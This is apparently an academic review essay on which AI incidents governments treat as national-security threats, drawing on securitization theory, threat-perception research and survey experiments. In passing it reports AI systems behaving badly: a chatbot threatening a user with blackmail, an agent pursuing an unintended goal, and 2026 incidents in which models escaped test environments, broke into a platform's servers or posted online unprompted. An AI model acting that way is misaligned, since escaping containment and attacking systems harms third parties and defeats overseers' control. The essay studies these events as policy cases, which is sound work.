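# Which kinds of AI incident invite a national-security framing

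## What it means to treat an AI incident as a national-security matter

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or in which its use, its theft or the discovery of a new capability alarms the public. Governments leave some incidents to courts, police and product regulators, and hand others to intelligence agencies and defence ministries. Officials and the public can also interpret an incident in two ways. In a shared-hazard reading, they see it as a danger that the technology poses to everyone, rivals included. In a rival-threat reading, they see it as the act or the advantage of a hostile state. Rival governments have a reason to cooperate under the first reading and to arm under the second.

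Whether people treat an AI incident as a national-security matter might depend on who caused it, where the technology came from, what the system can do, who was harmed, or whether the error was a person's or the model's own. To separate these factors, we first need some terms from AI safety and the study of international security.

### Incidents and what goes wrong in them

The definition above is wider than the usual official one. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, reserves the word "incident" for actual harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water and health care, whose failure would endanger a country), violates rights, or damages property, communities or the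 environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The wider definition works better for studying how governments react, because a government can respond to a stolen model, or to a company's announcement that its new model can break into computer networks, before anyone is harmed.

Misuse means that a person or group uses an AI system to do harm. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developer or user did not intend, and it can happen without anyone meaning harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fitted the training but was not the intended one. The report also mentions that an early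 version of a leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail, which nobody had intended.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they do not stop it in time. Specialists often reserve the phrase for much worse cases. Bengio and colleagues apply it to systems operating outside anyone's control when "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition because it singles out catastrophes, which call for a different kind of emergency planning. That definition is sensible for planners, but it would exclude an agent that escapes its test environment and runs for a weekend before engineers shut it off, and a government might well react strongly to such an incident.

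*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that writers often closely link loss of control to misalignment. But humans can also lose control when a system does what its user wants, for example if the user instructs it to undermine human oversight. And a chatbot that sends threats is misaligned even if its developer can switch it off at any moment.

None of these categories determines how a government will respond. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident should move from national handling to international coordination. Without such criteria, officials have considerable discretion, and much depends on how they describe the incident.

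### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of how such descriptions work in their book *Security* (1998). They used the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to count as an urgent threat that justifies exceptional measures. In their view, being dangerous is not enough to make an issue a security matter. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks, yet governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

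The process begins when a speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its survival. The theory calls this valuable thing the referent object. It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a national identity or an ecosystem. An audience then has to accept the claim. This may be the general public or a small circle of political, economic or military leaders. If the audience accepts, the speaker gains licence to take measures that the normal rules would not allow.

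Wæver took the underlying idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some sentences, such as "I do" at a wedding, perform an action instead of describing one. Similarly, a minister who calls an event a threat to national security is claiming a special right to stop it. Until the audience accepts this claim, it is only a "securitizing move", which can fail. *Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, lists a favourable setting and the speaker's legitimacy among the conditions that help a move succeed.

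Suppose an AI agent knocks out the booking systems of a dozen hospitals, and the interior minister goes on television to call it an attack on the nation's survival. If parliament ignores him and the health regulator opens an inquiry, his statement is only a securitizing move. The securitization succeeds if parliament lets the government seize the developer's servers without a warrant. Whether the nation's survival was ever in doubt is a separate question either way.

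Later scholars thought this account relied too much on speeches. Baele and Thomson describe work on practices that make an issue a security matter with little or no public drama, such as linking security databases to civilian ones or founding specialist institutions. An AI incident could reach a security agency in the same way, and a search for alarming speeches would miss such cases.

Exceptional measures can also loosen rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create an almost irresistible argument against regulating it, because they turn a choice with several reasonable answers into a question of national survival. The exceptional measure after an incident could therefore be an exemption from regulation for domestic developers.

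### Riskification

Governments also deal with serious dangers in a slower way, without declaring an emergency or identifying an enemy. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012), a study of the politics of climate change, calls this riskification. It distinguishes a threat, which directly causes harm, like an army at the border, from a risk, which lies in the conditions that make harm possible. Securitization defends something against a threat, whereas riskification tries to govern those conditions through precautions meant to last. In the hospital case, a government taking this approach would ask why one agent could reach the systems of twelve hospitals, and would write rules about access.

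Corry argued that risk politics has its own logic, with its own advantages and dangers. This was a response to scholars who saw talk of risk as another form of securitization, a way to make exceptional measures permanent and aim them at merely hypothetical dangers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the idea to AI and takes a position between these two views. It distinguishes threat-based securitization, "risk-based securitization" and ordinary politics, in which governments trade a danger off against other goods. The worry behind the dispute is fair and probably matters more than the label. Precautions that name no enemy can still be security measures, and they may outlast an emergency.

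The difference shows in American documents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five texts by government bodies, technical organizations and news media, and closely compared two of the official ones. One, a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, contains 696 references to China. Militarization accounted for 10.67% of the coded passages in that report and 1.60% of those in the other document, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Regulation accounted for 3.34% and 20.32%, respectively. The documents came from bodies with very different jobs, and neither was a response to a particular incident, so the comparison is more useful for illustrating the two vocabularies than for explaining them.

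### Security treatment and blame

From here it is tempting to put security and an enemy on one side, and risk and no enemy on the other. That runs two questions together. One is whether security agencies and security powers take over the handling of the incident. The other is whether officials blame a rival state, or at least fear that a rival will profit. An incident can bring either without the other, as these invented cases show:

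| | Officials point to a rival state | Officials point to no rival |
|---|---|---|
| Security agencies and powers take over | An intelligence agency takes charge after an AI-run attack on a power grid, and the government names the foreign service behind it. | A government uses emergency powers to block the release of a domestic model that can help design a pathogen. |
| Ordinary institutions stay in charge | Officials say that a foreign state made a fake video of a candidate, and leave the rebuttal to the election commission. | A chatbot gives patients the wrong doses, and the health regulator orders its withdrawal. |

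The texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied show a similar spread, at least in their wording. The commission's report ties national security to a named adversary. The 2023 order lists biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among "national security dangers" but treats them mostly as risks to manage. A 2024 US State Department statement on AI describes neither an immediate threat nor an adversary. A one-sentence declaration published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its language is as grave as security language gets, and it presents all of humanity as under threat, which scholars call macrosecuritization.

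A government can blame a rival state for an AI incident and still leave ordinary institutions in charge of the response. It may lack the means to retaliate, or may judge the harm too small to justify retaliating. This is probably the combination that people overlook most easily, because a hostile state seems to call for a security response almost by definition.

Officials can also treat an incident as a rival threat when no foreign actor was involved. If a model built at home fails, for example, they may worry mainly that a pause would let a foreign competitor catch up.

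Measures a state takes for its own national security can also protect other countries, so the framing does not show who ends up safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a US government that makes AI companies guard the weights of their best models, the trained parameters that make a model work, so that China cannot copy them. The motive is rivalry, but the same security would also keep the models from criminals and terrorists everywhere. A state that made its developers limit what their models can do in biology, only to protect itself, could likewise protect its neighbours.

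### Four markers for reading a case

Nobody can directly observe how officials interpret an AI incident, but most cases leave four kinds of evidence: the words officials use, the agency that leads the response, the legal power it invokes, and whether anyone in government names a foreign state.

Wording is the quickest evidence to collect. "Adversary" and urgent calls to action suggest a threat, while "regulation", "monitoring" and attention to underlying causes suggest a risk. But wording is also easy to misread, especially across languages. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which terms appear together more often than chance would predict in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The term most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European Union's texts and "robustness" in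 the American ones. The term most closely tied to *anquan* in the Chinese texts was "stability". A Chinese official who raises the *anquan* of AI could mean a faulty product, public order or a foreign enemy, and readers can tell which only from the context.

The lead agency is firmer evidence. A consumer regulator or an ordinary police force in charge points to normal politics, while an intelligence service or a military command points to security treatment. Some agencies fall between the two. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that concern about AI has drawn in the US Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency and its office for countering weapons of mass destruction. With a department like that, it matters whether it runs the response or only advises those who do.

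Legal powers range from the routine to the extraordinary. The 2023 order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider that duty part of normal politics, since drug makers and the aviation industry have similar duties. They think a scheme for the government to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. Emergency decrees and secrecy orders are at the extraordinary end.

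The formal way to name a foreign state is through attribution, which is a finding, with a stated degree of confidence, of who was behind an act. An official who names a criminal gang or a company with headquarters abroad has not yet accused a government. Nor has an official who mentions a state only as a competitor, though the remark may still signal a rival-threat reading. Anyone using this marker should therefore note the role in which the state appears.

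Only the naming of a state bears directly on blame, while the other three markers bear on whether the incident is being treated as a security matter. Alarming words are the weakest evidence of the three, because they may be only a failed attempt to get the incident treated that way. A change of lead agency or the use of an exceptional power shows that somebody with authority accepted the claim, so when words and acts conflict, the acts should usually count for more. But security agencies often work in secret, so an incident that looks ordinary in public may still be treated as a security matter.

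One existing scheme looks similar and measures something else. The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses a language model to classify about 1,600 reports from the public AI Incident Database. Part of the classification concerns national security. *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) lists five categories of impact:

- physical security and critical infrastructure
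- information warfare and intelligence security
- sovereignty and government functions
- economic and technological security
- societal stability and human rights

The tracker also classifies how imminent and how novel the threat was, and how autonomously the AI system acted. The grade reflects the impact on the main target country, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact Framework*.

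By this measure, serious incidents are becoming more common. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact* page counts 10 incidents with a high overall rating (4 or more) in 2023 and 29 in 2024, and attributes the large majority of reported incidents to AI systems under human control. The numbers are small and the reports voluntary, and the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* cautions that the team has spot-checked the classifications but not yet validated them systematically. More importantly, the grades describe harm, and neither the five categories nor the three threat traits cover who led the response, under what law, or whether officials blamed another state. An attack that badly damaged a power company could receive a high grade even if the government left the matter to the company's insurers, and a fake video that fooled nobody could receive a low grade and still set off a diplomatic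 crisis.

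## Three explanations of why some incidents are read as threats from a rival

The four markers help an observer tell how a government read an AI incident, but not why. Scholars of international politics and public policy have proposed answers to similar questions, mostly with weapons, alliances and natural disasters in mind. One answer, the perpetrator explanation, is that the reading depends on who was behind the event. The danger explanation is that it depends on how much harm the technology can do, and the teller explanation is that it depends on who described the event and to whom.

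### The perpetrator decides

In *Constructing International Politics*, Alexander Wendt (1995) writes that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not. The paper is a reply to John Mearsheimer, a neorealist political scientist who holds that states respond mainly to the distribution of material power because they have no government above them to protect them. Wendt accepts that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, but he argues that weapons and money matter only through what states have come to believe about each other.

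States form those beliefs from how they treat each other. If one state arms, others feel threatened and arm too, and each ends up with good reason to distrust the rest. Conciliatory behaviour can undo this, and Wendt cites Soviet policy in the late 1980s as an example. The same AI hacking tool would therefore alarm Washington if China had it, but hardly at all if Britain did, and the alarm over China could fade if relations improved. Where distrust is deep, states assume the worst about each other, so officials would probably take an ambiguous accident at a rival's laboratory for something deliberate.

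Research on in-groups (the groups people consider themselves part of) and out-groups (those they don't) leads to a similar expectation. *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) compares two predictions. Realists expect people to feel threatened when another group is more powerful than their own, and social identity theorists expect a shared sense of identity to reduce that feeling.

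Rivalry may also draw attention away from dangers that have no perpetrator. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Buzan and Wæver's suggestion that people rally more durably around a state or civilization than around humanity, because a state has a clear "other" to define itself against. They also cite the scholar Nathan Sears, who blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of most past attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity.

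The perpetrator explanation is harder to apply when nobody intended harm. For example, an AI model that escapes its developer's control is neither friend nor enemy. The explanation could still apply if people treat the developer's home country as the perpetrator, but Wendt's example gives no evidence that they do.

### The danger decides

Stephen Walt, another political scientist, began with a puzzle in the work of his teacher Kenneth Waltz, who argued that states ally against the strongest state. *Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988) reports that in 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%. If Waltz was right, other states should have allied against the United States, but most of the rich ones allied with it.

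Walt argued that states ally against the greatest threat, and that power is only one part of threat. In a 2024 interview in Fletcher Security Review, *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism*, he lists three others: how near the state is, whether its forces look designed for conquest, and whether it seems to want to overturn the existing order. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States, but it was close to Western Europe and Japan and had an army built for attack. Walt also mentions the 1991 war, in which some thirty countries with a combined economic output about a hundred times Iraq's joined forces to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Fear of Iraq's power alone would hardly explain a coalition that size.

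Walt was writing about how states choose allies, so applying his list to AI incidents means interpreting it loosely. Power becomes what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software or helping to design a pathogen. Offensive capability becomes whether the model helps attackers more than defenders. Distance matters little on a computer network, and the nearest equivalent is exposure, meaning whose hospitals, banks and power stations the model could harm. Intentions are hard to apply because a newly discovered capability doesn't have any.

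Walt and Wendt also overlap on intentions. In his 1988 article, Walt notes that if two states are equally powerful, the one that seems more aggressive is more threatening. Wendt thought neorealists would probably agree with him about the British and North Korean weapons, but he objected that a theory built only on material capabilities could not explain the difference. Some of Walt's best evidence therefore supports both men. In the Fletcher Security Review interview, he says that Finland and Sweden gave up neutrality because Russia had come to look more dangerous and more willing to take risks, although it was no stronger than the Soviet Union had been.

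To test the two explanations separately, it makes sense to count intentions under the perpetrator explanation, and capability, offensive use and exposure under the danger explanation. The danger explanation is then narrower than the theory Walt defends, so evidence against it would not refute him.

### The teller decides

Securitization theory gives the most weight to the speaker who calls an event a security matter. Thierry Balzacq, an influential critic of the theory's original form, argued in 2005 that besides choosing the right words, a speaker has to fit the claim to what a particular audience already feels and fears, and that outside circumstances have to make it believable. A minister who blames a blackout on hostile AI might convince a defence committee in a week of military tension but fail to convince a trade committee in a quiet month. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* names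 the audience as the component of the theory most in need of development. If nobody can say in advance which audience has to agree, it is hard to predict when a claim will succeed.

There is some evidence that a speaker's institution affects how they describe AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that militarization made up 43.7% of the coded passages in a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, and a far smaller share in President Biden's executive order. They conclude that government bodies describe AI in ways that suit their mandates. They also consider whether the party in power explains the pattern, since most of the threat-heavy texts date from President Trump's first term, but they had too few texts to decide. A report about national security would be full of military terms whoever wrote it, so this comparison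 probably overstates the institution's effect.

The political scientist John Kingdon described three mostly separate streams in policymaking: problems competing for attention, ready-made policy proposals, and politics, which includes the national mood. When they meet, a window for policy change opens. Kingdon called a disaster that helps to open it a focusing event. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes his description of policy entrepreneurs, people who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Someone who has wanted to ban Chinese AI models for years could use almost any accident involving one to argue for a ban, and a campaigner for licensing AI companies could use the same accident to argue for licences. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* also describes entrepreneurs who use narratives to shape how people interpret an event.

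Thomas Birkland made Kingdon's idea easier to measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, repeats his definition of a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or community, or reveals possible harm to it, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. AI incidents often don't meet the last condition, because a company may know about one for weeks before anyone else does.

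Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which will have an effect. DeLeo and colleagues give examples of both outcomes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because opposing sides fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

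Birkland, however, treats the teller as only part of the explanation. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on his work list media coverage, the voices mobilized to discuss an issue and the tone of the discussion among the things that make a disaster more focal. They also list damage, deaths and scope, which belong to the danger explanation.

### Why July 2026 and not earlier

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, applies the teller explanation to recent AI incidents. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped a test of its hacking abilities. It and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had together reached the open internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched its records and found three similar incidents.

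American politicians reacted quickly. On August 3 the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the incident "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant data.

The essay's author found the surprise more surprising than the hack. Over the previous nine months, most incidents with similar lessons had passed with little reaction:

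- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate most of a campaign. The report made front pages, but Congress managed only a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies.
- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken out of a test environment and, without instruction, posted on public web pages.
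- On July 1 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that it believed to be the first documented attacker run by AI from start to finish.

The author suspects that the July events stood out largely because of how they were presented. AI companies have authority on the subject, and this time they stressed that the events mattered. By contrast, Anthropic had put the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page technical document, the details of the Mexican case came from less well-known security firms, and JadePuffer reached few readers beyond specialist outlets. The author acknowledges that the July events also made a good story, close to science fiction, and that technical openness may have helped. The author recommends treating warning shots as things people make, and building institutions that bring important incidents to officials' attention.

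A developer's emphasis cannot be enough to prompt a strong government response. Anthropic gave the Chinese campaign, which is on the author's own list, a dedicated public report, and Washington still did little. In July, both companies publicized their incidents, but the letters that the essay describes concerned OpenAI's. In a footnote, the author concedes that OpenAI's incident was more serious because its model developed a zero-day exploit, an attack through a software flaw unknown to the software's makers, and that this may partly explain why Congress and the attorneys general singled OpenAI out. That favours the danger explanation, although OpenAI's disclosure also came first, and officials may have reacted to it for that reason.

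Exposure could also explain some of the silence. The Mexican case did far more damage than the July one, but its victims were Mexican, so American officials had less reason to feel threatened. Timing is another possible explanation. DeLeo and colleagues report that windows for change usually open as experience of a problem builds up, rather than after a single event. If so, the incidents that the author regards as ignored may have prepared officials to react in July.

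It is also unclear how much attention the July incident drew. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reproduces a reporter's notes on Altman's visit to Capitol Hill after the incident. Altman replied "not really" when asked whether Hugging Face had come up. He had an interest in playing the incident down, but letters asking for a briefing and for records to be preserved are also a modest response.

The essay measures attention to incidents, not whether officials treat them as security matters or whom they blame. The passages it quotes from the letters criticize OpenAI's controls and name no foreign state. The teller explanation may well explain which incidents officials notice better than it explains how they interpret them.

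### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations give different forecasts for four kinds of incident.

| | Perpetrator decides | Danger decides | Teller decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state misuses AI | Officials blame the state and involve security agencies, even if the damage is slight. | Security agencies take over only if the attack could do grave harm. | The case becomes a rival threat if someone with authority publicizes it as one, and otherwise fades. |
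| A domestic model gets out of control | Officials treat it as a company's failure and leave it to ordinary institutions. | Security agencies take over if the model is capable enough, with no rival involved. | The response follows whoever takes up the case, whether a defence committee or a consumer regulator. |
| A foreign model gets out of control | Officials see a threat if it comes from a rival and an accident if it comes from an ally. | They respond as they would to an equally capable domestic model. | It becomes a rival threat if people already seeking limits on foreign technology take it up. |
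| A dangerous capability appears, with no attacker | Officials stay calm while a friendly owner holds it and worry about a rival getting it. | Security agencies act before anyone is harmed. | Officials act if the developer stresses the danger, and overlook it in a technical appendix. |

A case in which a foreign model gets out of control is the clearest test between the perpetrator and danger explanations. Suppose a Chinese and a British model of equal ability cause the same accident in American hospitals. It would count against the perpetrator explanation if Washington responded to both in the same way, and against the danger explanation if it treated only the Chinese model as a threat. The perpetrator explanation would also be weakened if the government used emergency powers against a domestic model without mentioning a rival, or if it ignored a proven attack by a hostile state. A security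 crackdown on a weak and harmless foreign product would weaken the danger explanation.

The teller explanation is harder to disprove, because once an incident has caused alarm, anyone can find someone who described it persuasively. A fair test has to record who announced the incident, and how, before the response is known. The explanation would be wrong if similar incidents drew similar responses regardless of who announced them, or if governments regularly took exceptional measures over incidents that nobody had promoted.

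Each explanation could also be right about a different part of the response. Suppose danger decides whether security agencies take over, and the perpetrator's identity decides whether officials blame a rival. If a weak Chinese chatbot gave bad medical advice, officials would then blame Beijing, but security agencies would not take over. They would take over if a powerful American model escaped its developer, even though officials would not blame a rival.

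## What survey experiments show about how the public classifies attacks

Real incidents are a poor test of the three explanations because the features that might matter usually occur together. A hostile state usually has better hackers than a lone criminal, chooses more important targets and gets more coverage, so any of these could explain a strong reaction to its attack. Researchers can separate these features by inventing incidents and asking people to judge them. They have done this often for cyberattacks but hardly at all for AI incidents, so the cyberattack studies are the best guide for now.

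### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, a computer builds each scenario by drawing one item at random from each of several lists, such as lists of attackers and targets. Over thousands of scenarios, each attacker appears with much the same mix of targets and damage. So if respondents judge attacks by a foreign country differently, on average, from attacks by an unknown actor, the attacker must be the reason.

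Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023), in *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, used a survey experiment to find out which attacks people call cyberterrorism. They analysed the answers of 3,036 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, who judged 21,238 scenarios, seven each. Each scenario specified an attacker, method, motive, outcome and target, and respondents said whether they would call it cyberterrorism. The label matters because governments can use far-reaching powers against attacks they treat as terrorism.

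The table shows how much some of the features changed the share of people who chose the label, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Feature | Compared with | All three countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers with ties to a foreign government | A foreign country | +3.8 | +3.3* |
| Unaffiliated group of hackers | A foreign country | −4.1 | −2.2* |
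| Lone hacker | A foreign country | −7.3 | −3.4* |
| Unknown actor | A foreign country | −8.7 | −8.6 |
| Aim of overthrowing the government | Revenge | +6.7 | +4.1 |
| Unknown motive | Revenge | −3.1 | −3.3 |
| Stolen data made public | No damage | +9.0 | +4.9 |
| Major explosion | No damage | +5.4 | +1.5* |
| Power station as target | Military facility | −4.1 | −3.4 |
| Shopping mall as target | Military facility | −9.6 | −5.2 |

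Suppose that 60 people in 100 would use the label for a cyberattack in which a foreign country takes revenge on a military facility and does no damage. Now suppose that an unknown attacker breaks into a shopping mall's computers and publishes its customers' data. The unknown attacker takes away 8.7 points and the mall 9.6, while the published data add 9.0, so about 51 people would still use the label. If investigators then catch a lone hacker, the number barely moves, to 52. If they name a foreign country instead, it rises to 59. (Adding the effects up like this assumes that each stays the same whatever it comes with, which is only roughly true.)

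Some scholars had expected the opposite, that an unknown attacker would frighten people more. The result for unknown attackers is also the most robust one in the American sample, where no other type of attacker differed clearly from a foreign country. Whether the attacker had been identified seems to have mattered more to Americans than who the attacker was.

But the study measured whether people applied a label, and they may withhold it because of how they define it. Someone who thinks of terrorism as the work of organizations won't use the term for a lone hacker, however alarming the hack. Connor Huff and Joshua Kertzer found something like this for conventional terrorism in *How the Public Defines Terrorism* (2018). Shandler and colleagues report that Huff and Kertzer's respondents were readier to apply the label to organized groups than to individuals, and to bombings than to shootings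 or stabbings. The largest effect in the cyberterrorism study came from a change in wording. Calling the event "an attack" instead of "a cyberattack" made respondents 12.7 points less likely to apply the cyberterrorism label, presumably because the label contains "cyber".

The scenarios also mentioned only "a foreign country", so they can't show whether people would react differently to an attack by Britain than to one by North Korea, which is the core of the perpetrator explanation.

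### Deaths and damage

If people judge attacks by how dangerous they are, they should care most about how much harm an attack does. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, using invented television news reports about an attack on a railway. They divided 1,848 people in the same three countries into five groups. Two groups saw a report of a derailment that killed seven passengers, and two saw a report that thieves had taken tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. In each pair, one report described a cyberattack and the other a conventional attack. The fifth group saw no report.

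Everyone then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes against the attacker from 1 to 6. Average support was 3.42 after the conventional derailment and 3.26 after the cyber derailment, a difference too small to be sure of. It was clearly lower, at 3.02, after the theft by cyberattack. The researchers concluded that a cyberattack has to kill before the public supports retaliation as strongly as it would after a conventional attack. They also found that anger, rather than anxiety or a sense of threat, linked the reports to support for retaliation. The evidence for this is weaker than the comparison between reports, because the researchers measured people's anger and could not assign it at random.

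The effect of lethality was modest, a gap of 0.4 points on a six-point scale. People who saw no report averaged 3.33, and a follow-up survey suggested that they had imagined an attack with many deaths. Among Americans, support did not differ clearly between any of the groups.

Other experiments disagree about whether greater harm increases support for retaliation. The World's *ladder theory part ii* (2022) describes one by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, in which respondents chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew and treated billions of dollars of damage much like several deaths. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) varied the means of attack, its scale, how certain the government was of the attacker and how long the discovery took. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale. Covertness, meaning late discovery and doubt about who was responsible, reduced support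 the most, including for physical attacks.

Doubt about who carried out an attack therefore seems to affect public demand for retaliation more consistently than the amount of damage does. AI incidents often involve both late discovery and doubt, since a developer may find out what its model did only weeks later and may never learn who was using it. This evidence suggests that many AI incidents would produce weak public demand for retaliation, even when the harm is serious.

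### Suspicion of rivals

Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,025 people compared pairs of attacks on the United States. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40% certain that Britain was responsible for the other. Respondents chose whether to retaliate and against whom, and their support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, which appears to report the same experiment, adds that allies benefited more from the uncertainty than rivals did. When the evidence was weak, respondents relied on what they already thought of the suspected country.

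This is the most direct experimental support for the perpetrator explanation, and it points to ambiguous incidents as the place where identity matters most.

People can suspect a rival of an attack without wanting to punish it. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to imagine an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attack was either armed or digital, and the attacker was the Iranian army, a group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no named sponsor.

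The researchers asked the 245 cadets in the last version to guess whether a state was behind the group, and 58% thought so. Iran was the most common guess (44 cadets), followed by China (29) and Russia (20). Yet 72% of these cadets preferred to retaliate against the group, and only 8% against the state they suspected. Even when the scenario stated that Iran sponsored the group, only 7% wanted an armed attack on Iran, compared with 27% when the Iranian army carried out the attack. Cadets tend to be more hawkish than civilians, so civilians may be even less willing to retaliate against a suspected sponsor.

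### The public and its leaders

A poll about a real hack produced similar results. In December 2020, shortly after the discovery that Russian intelligence had used SolarWinds software to spy on American companies and government agencies, pollsters asked 2,500 Americans how the country should respond. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 42% preferred a cyber or physical attack and another 42% preferred sanctions. When the pollsters described a hypothetical in-person theft of personal data with Russian backing, more than two thirds wanted an attack. The poll was not a strict experiment, because it compared a real hack with a hypothetical theft, but respondents apparently favored a much milder response when Russia acted through a network.

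Politicians of both parties were calling for retaliation at the time, so the poll also shows how much the public and its leaders can disagree. None of these experiments can predict what a government will do, because officials have intelligence that voters lack and are held responsible for what happens after a strike. The experiments are better at showing which responses a government would have to persuade its voters to accept.

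The poll is also a rough check on the teller explanation. President Trump played the hack down, while President-elect Biden promised to punish those responsible. Yet 43% of Republicans preferred a retaliatory attack, compared with 46% of Democrats, a much smaller gap than we would expect if people simply followed their party's leader. However, Trump's secretary of state had blamed Russia, so Republicans were hearing two messages.

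Agreement between the parties may matter more than either party's message alone. According to Shandler and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Debak Das found in 2017 that uncertainty lowers support for retaliation, but that some of this support returns when both parties agree on who was responsible.

### Attitudes to China and the AI race

Survey experiments on AI have mostly covered competition between countries rather than incidents. In an early experiment from a 2019 survey report, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told Americans that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a national security official and urged America to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third paired that risk with Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for the good of all.

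According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of that report, only the Musk article had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. The nationalist article changed little. Respondents already weakly favoured both investing more and cooperating with China, and many saw no conflict between the two.

Recent polls find the same mixture, with stronger feelings. RAND, an American research organization, surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 38% rated it 10. People who knew more about AI attached more importance to American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from broader views of China rather than from fear of the technology.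 That fits the perpetrator explanation, although the evidence is only correlational.

In the same survey, 78% rated oversight of the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, also asked whom people would trust to manage such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a form of management, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, so fear of a rival evidently does not rule out support for shared institutions.

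Voters also seem willing to accept trade-offs for safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, a majority in another Change Research poll had supported slowing China's AI development. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters favoured measures for safe deployment over a ban or no rules at all.

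These polls measure people's attitudes before an incident. Someone who ranks safety above winning the AI race might rank them differently after a Chinese model disables a hospital.

### Experiments on AI incidents themselves

The experiment closest to an AI incident appears in Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They told about 160 British and American participants that an AI system had hacked bank accounts, and varied whose idea the hack was. Participants rated the blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

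| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
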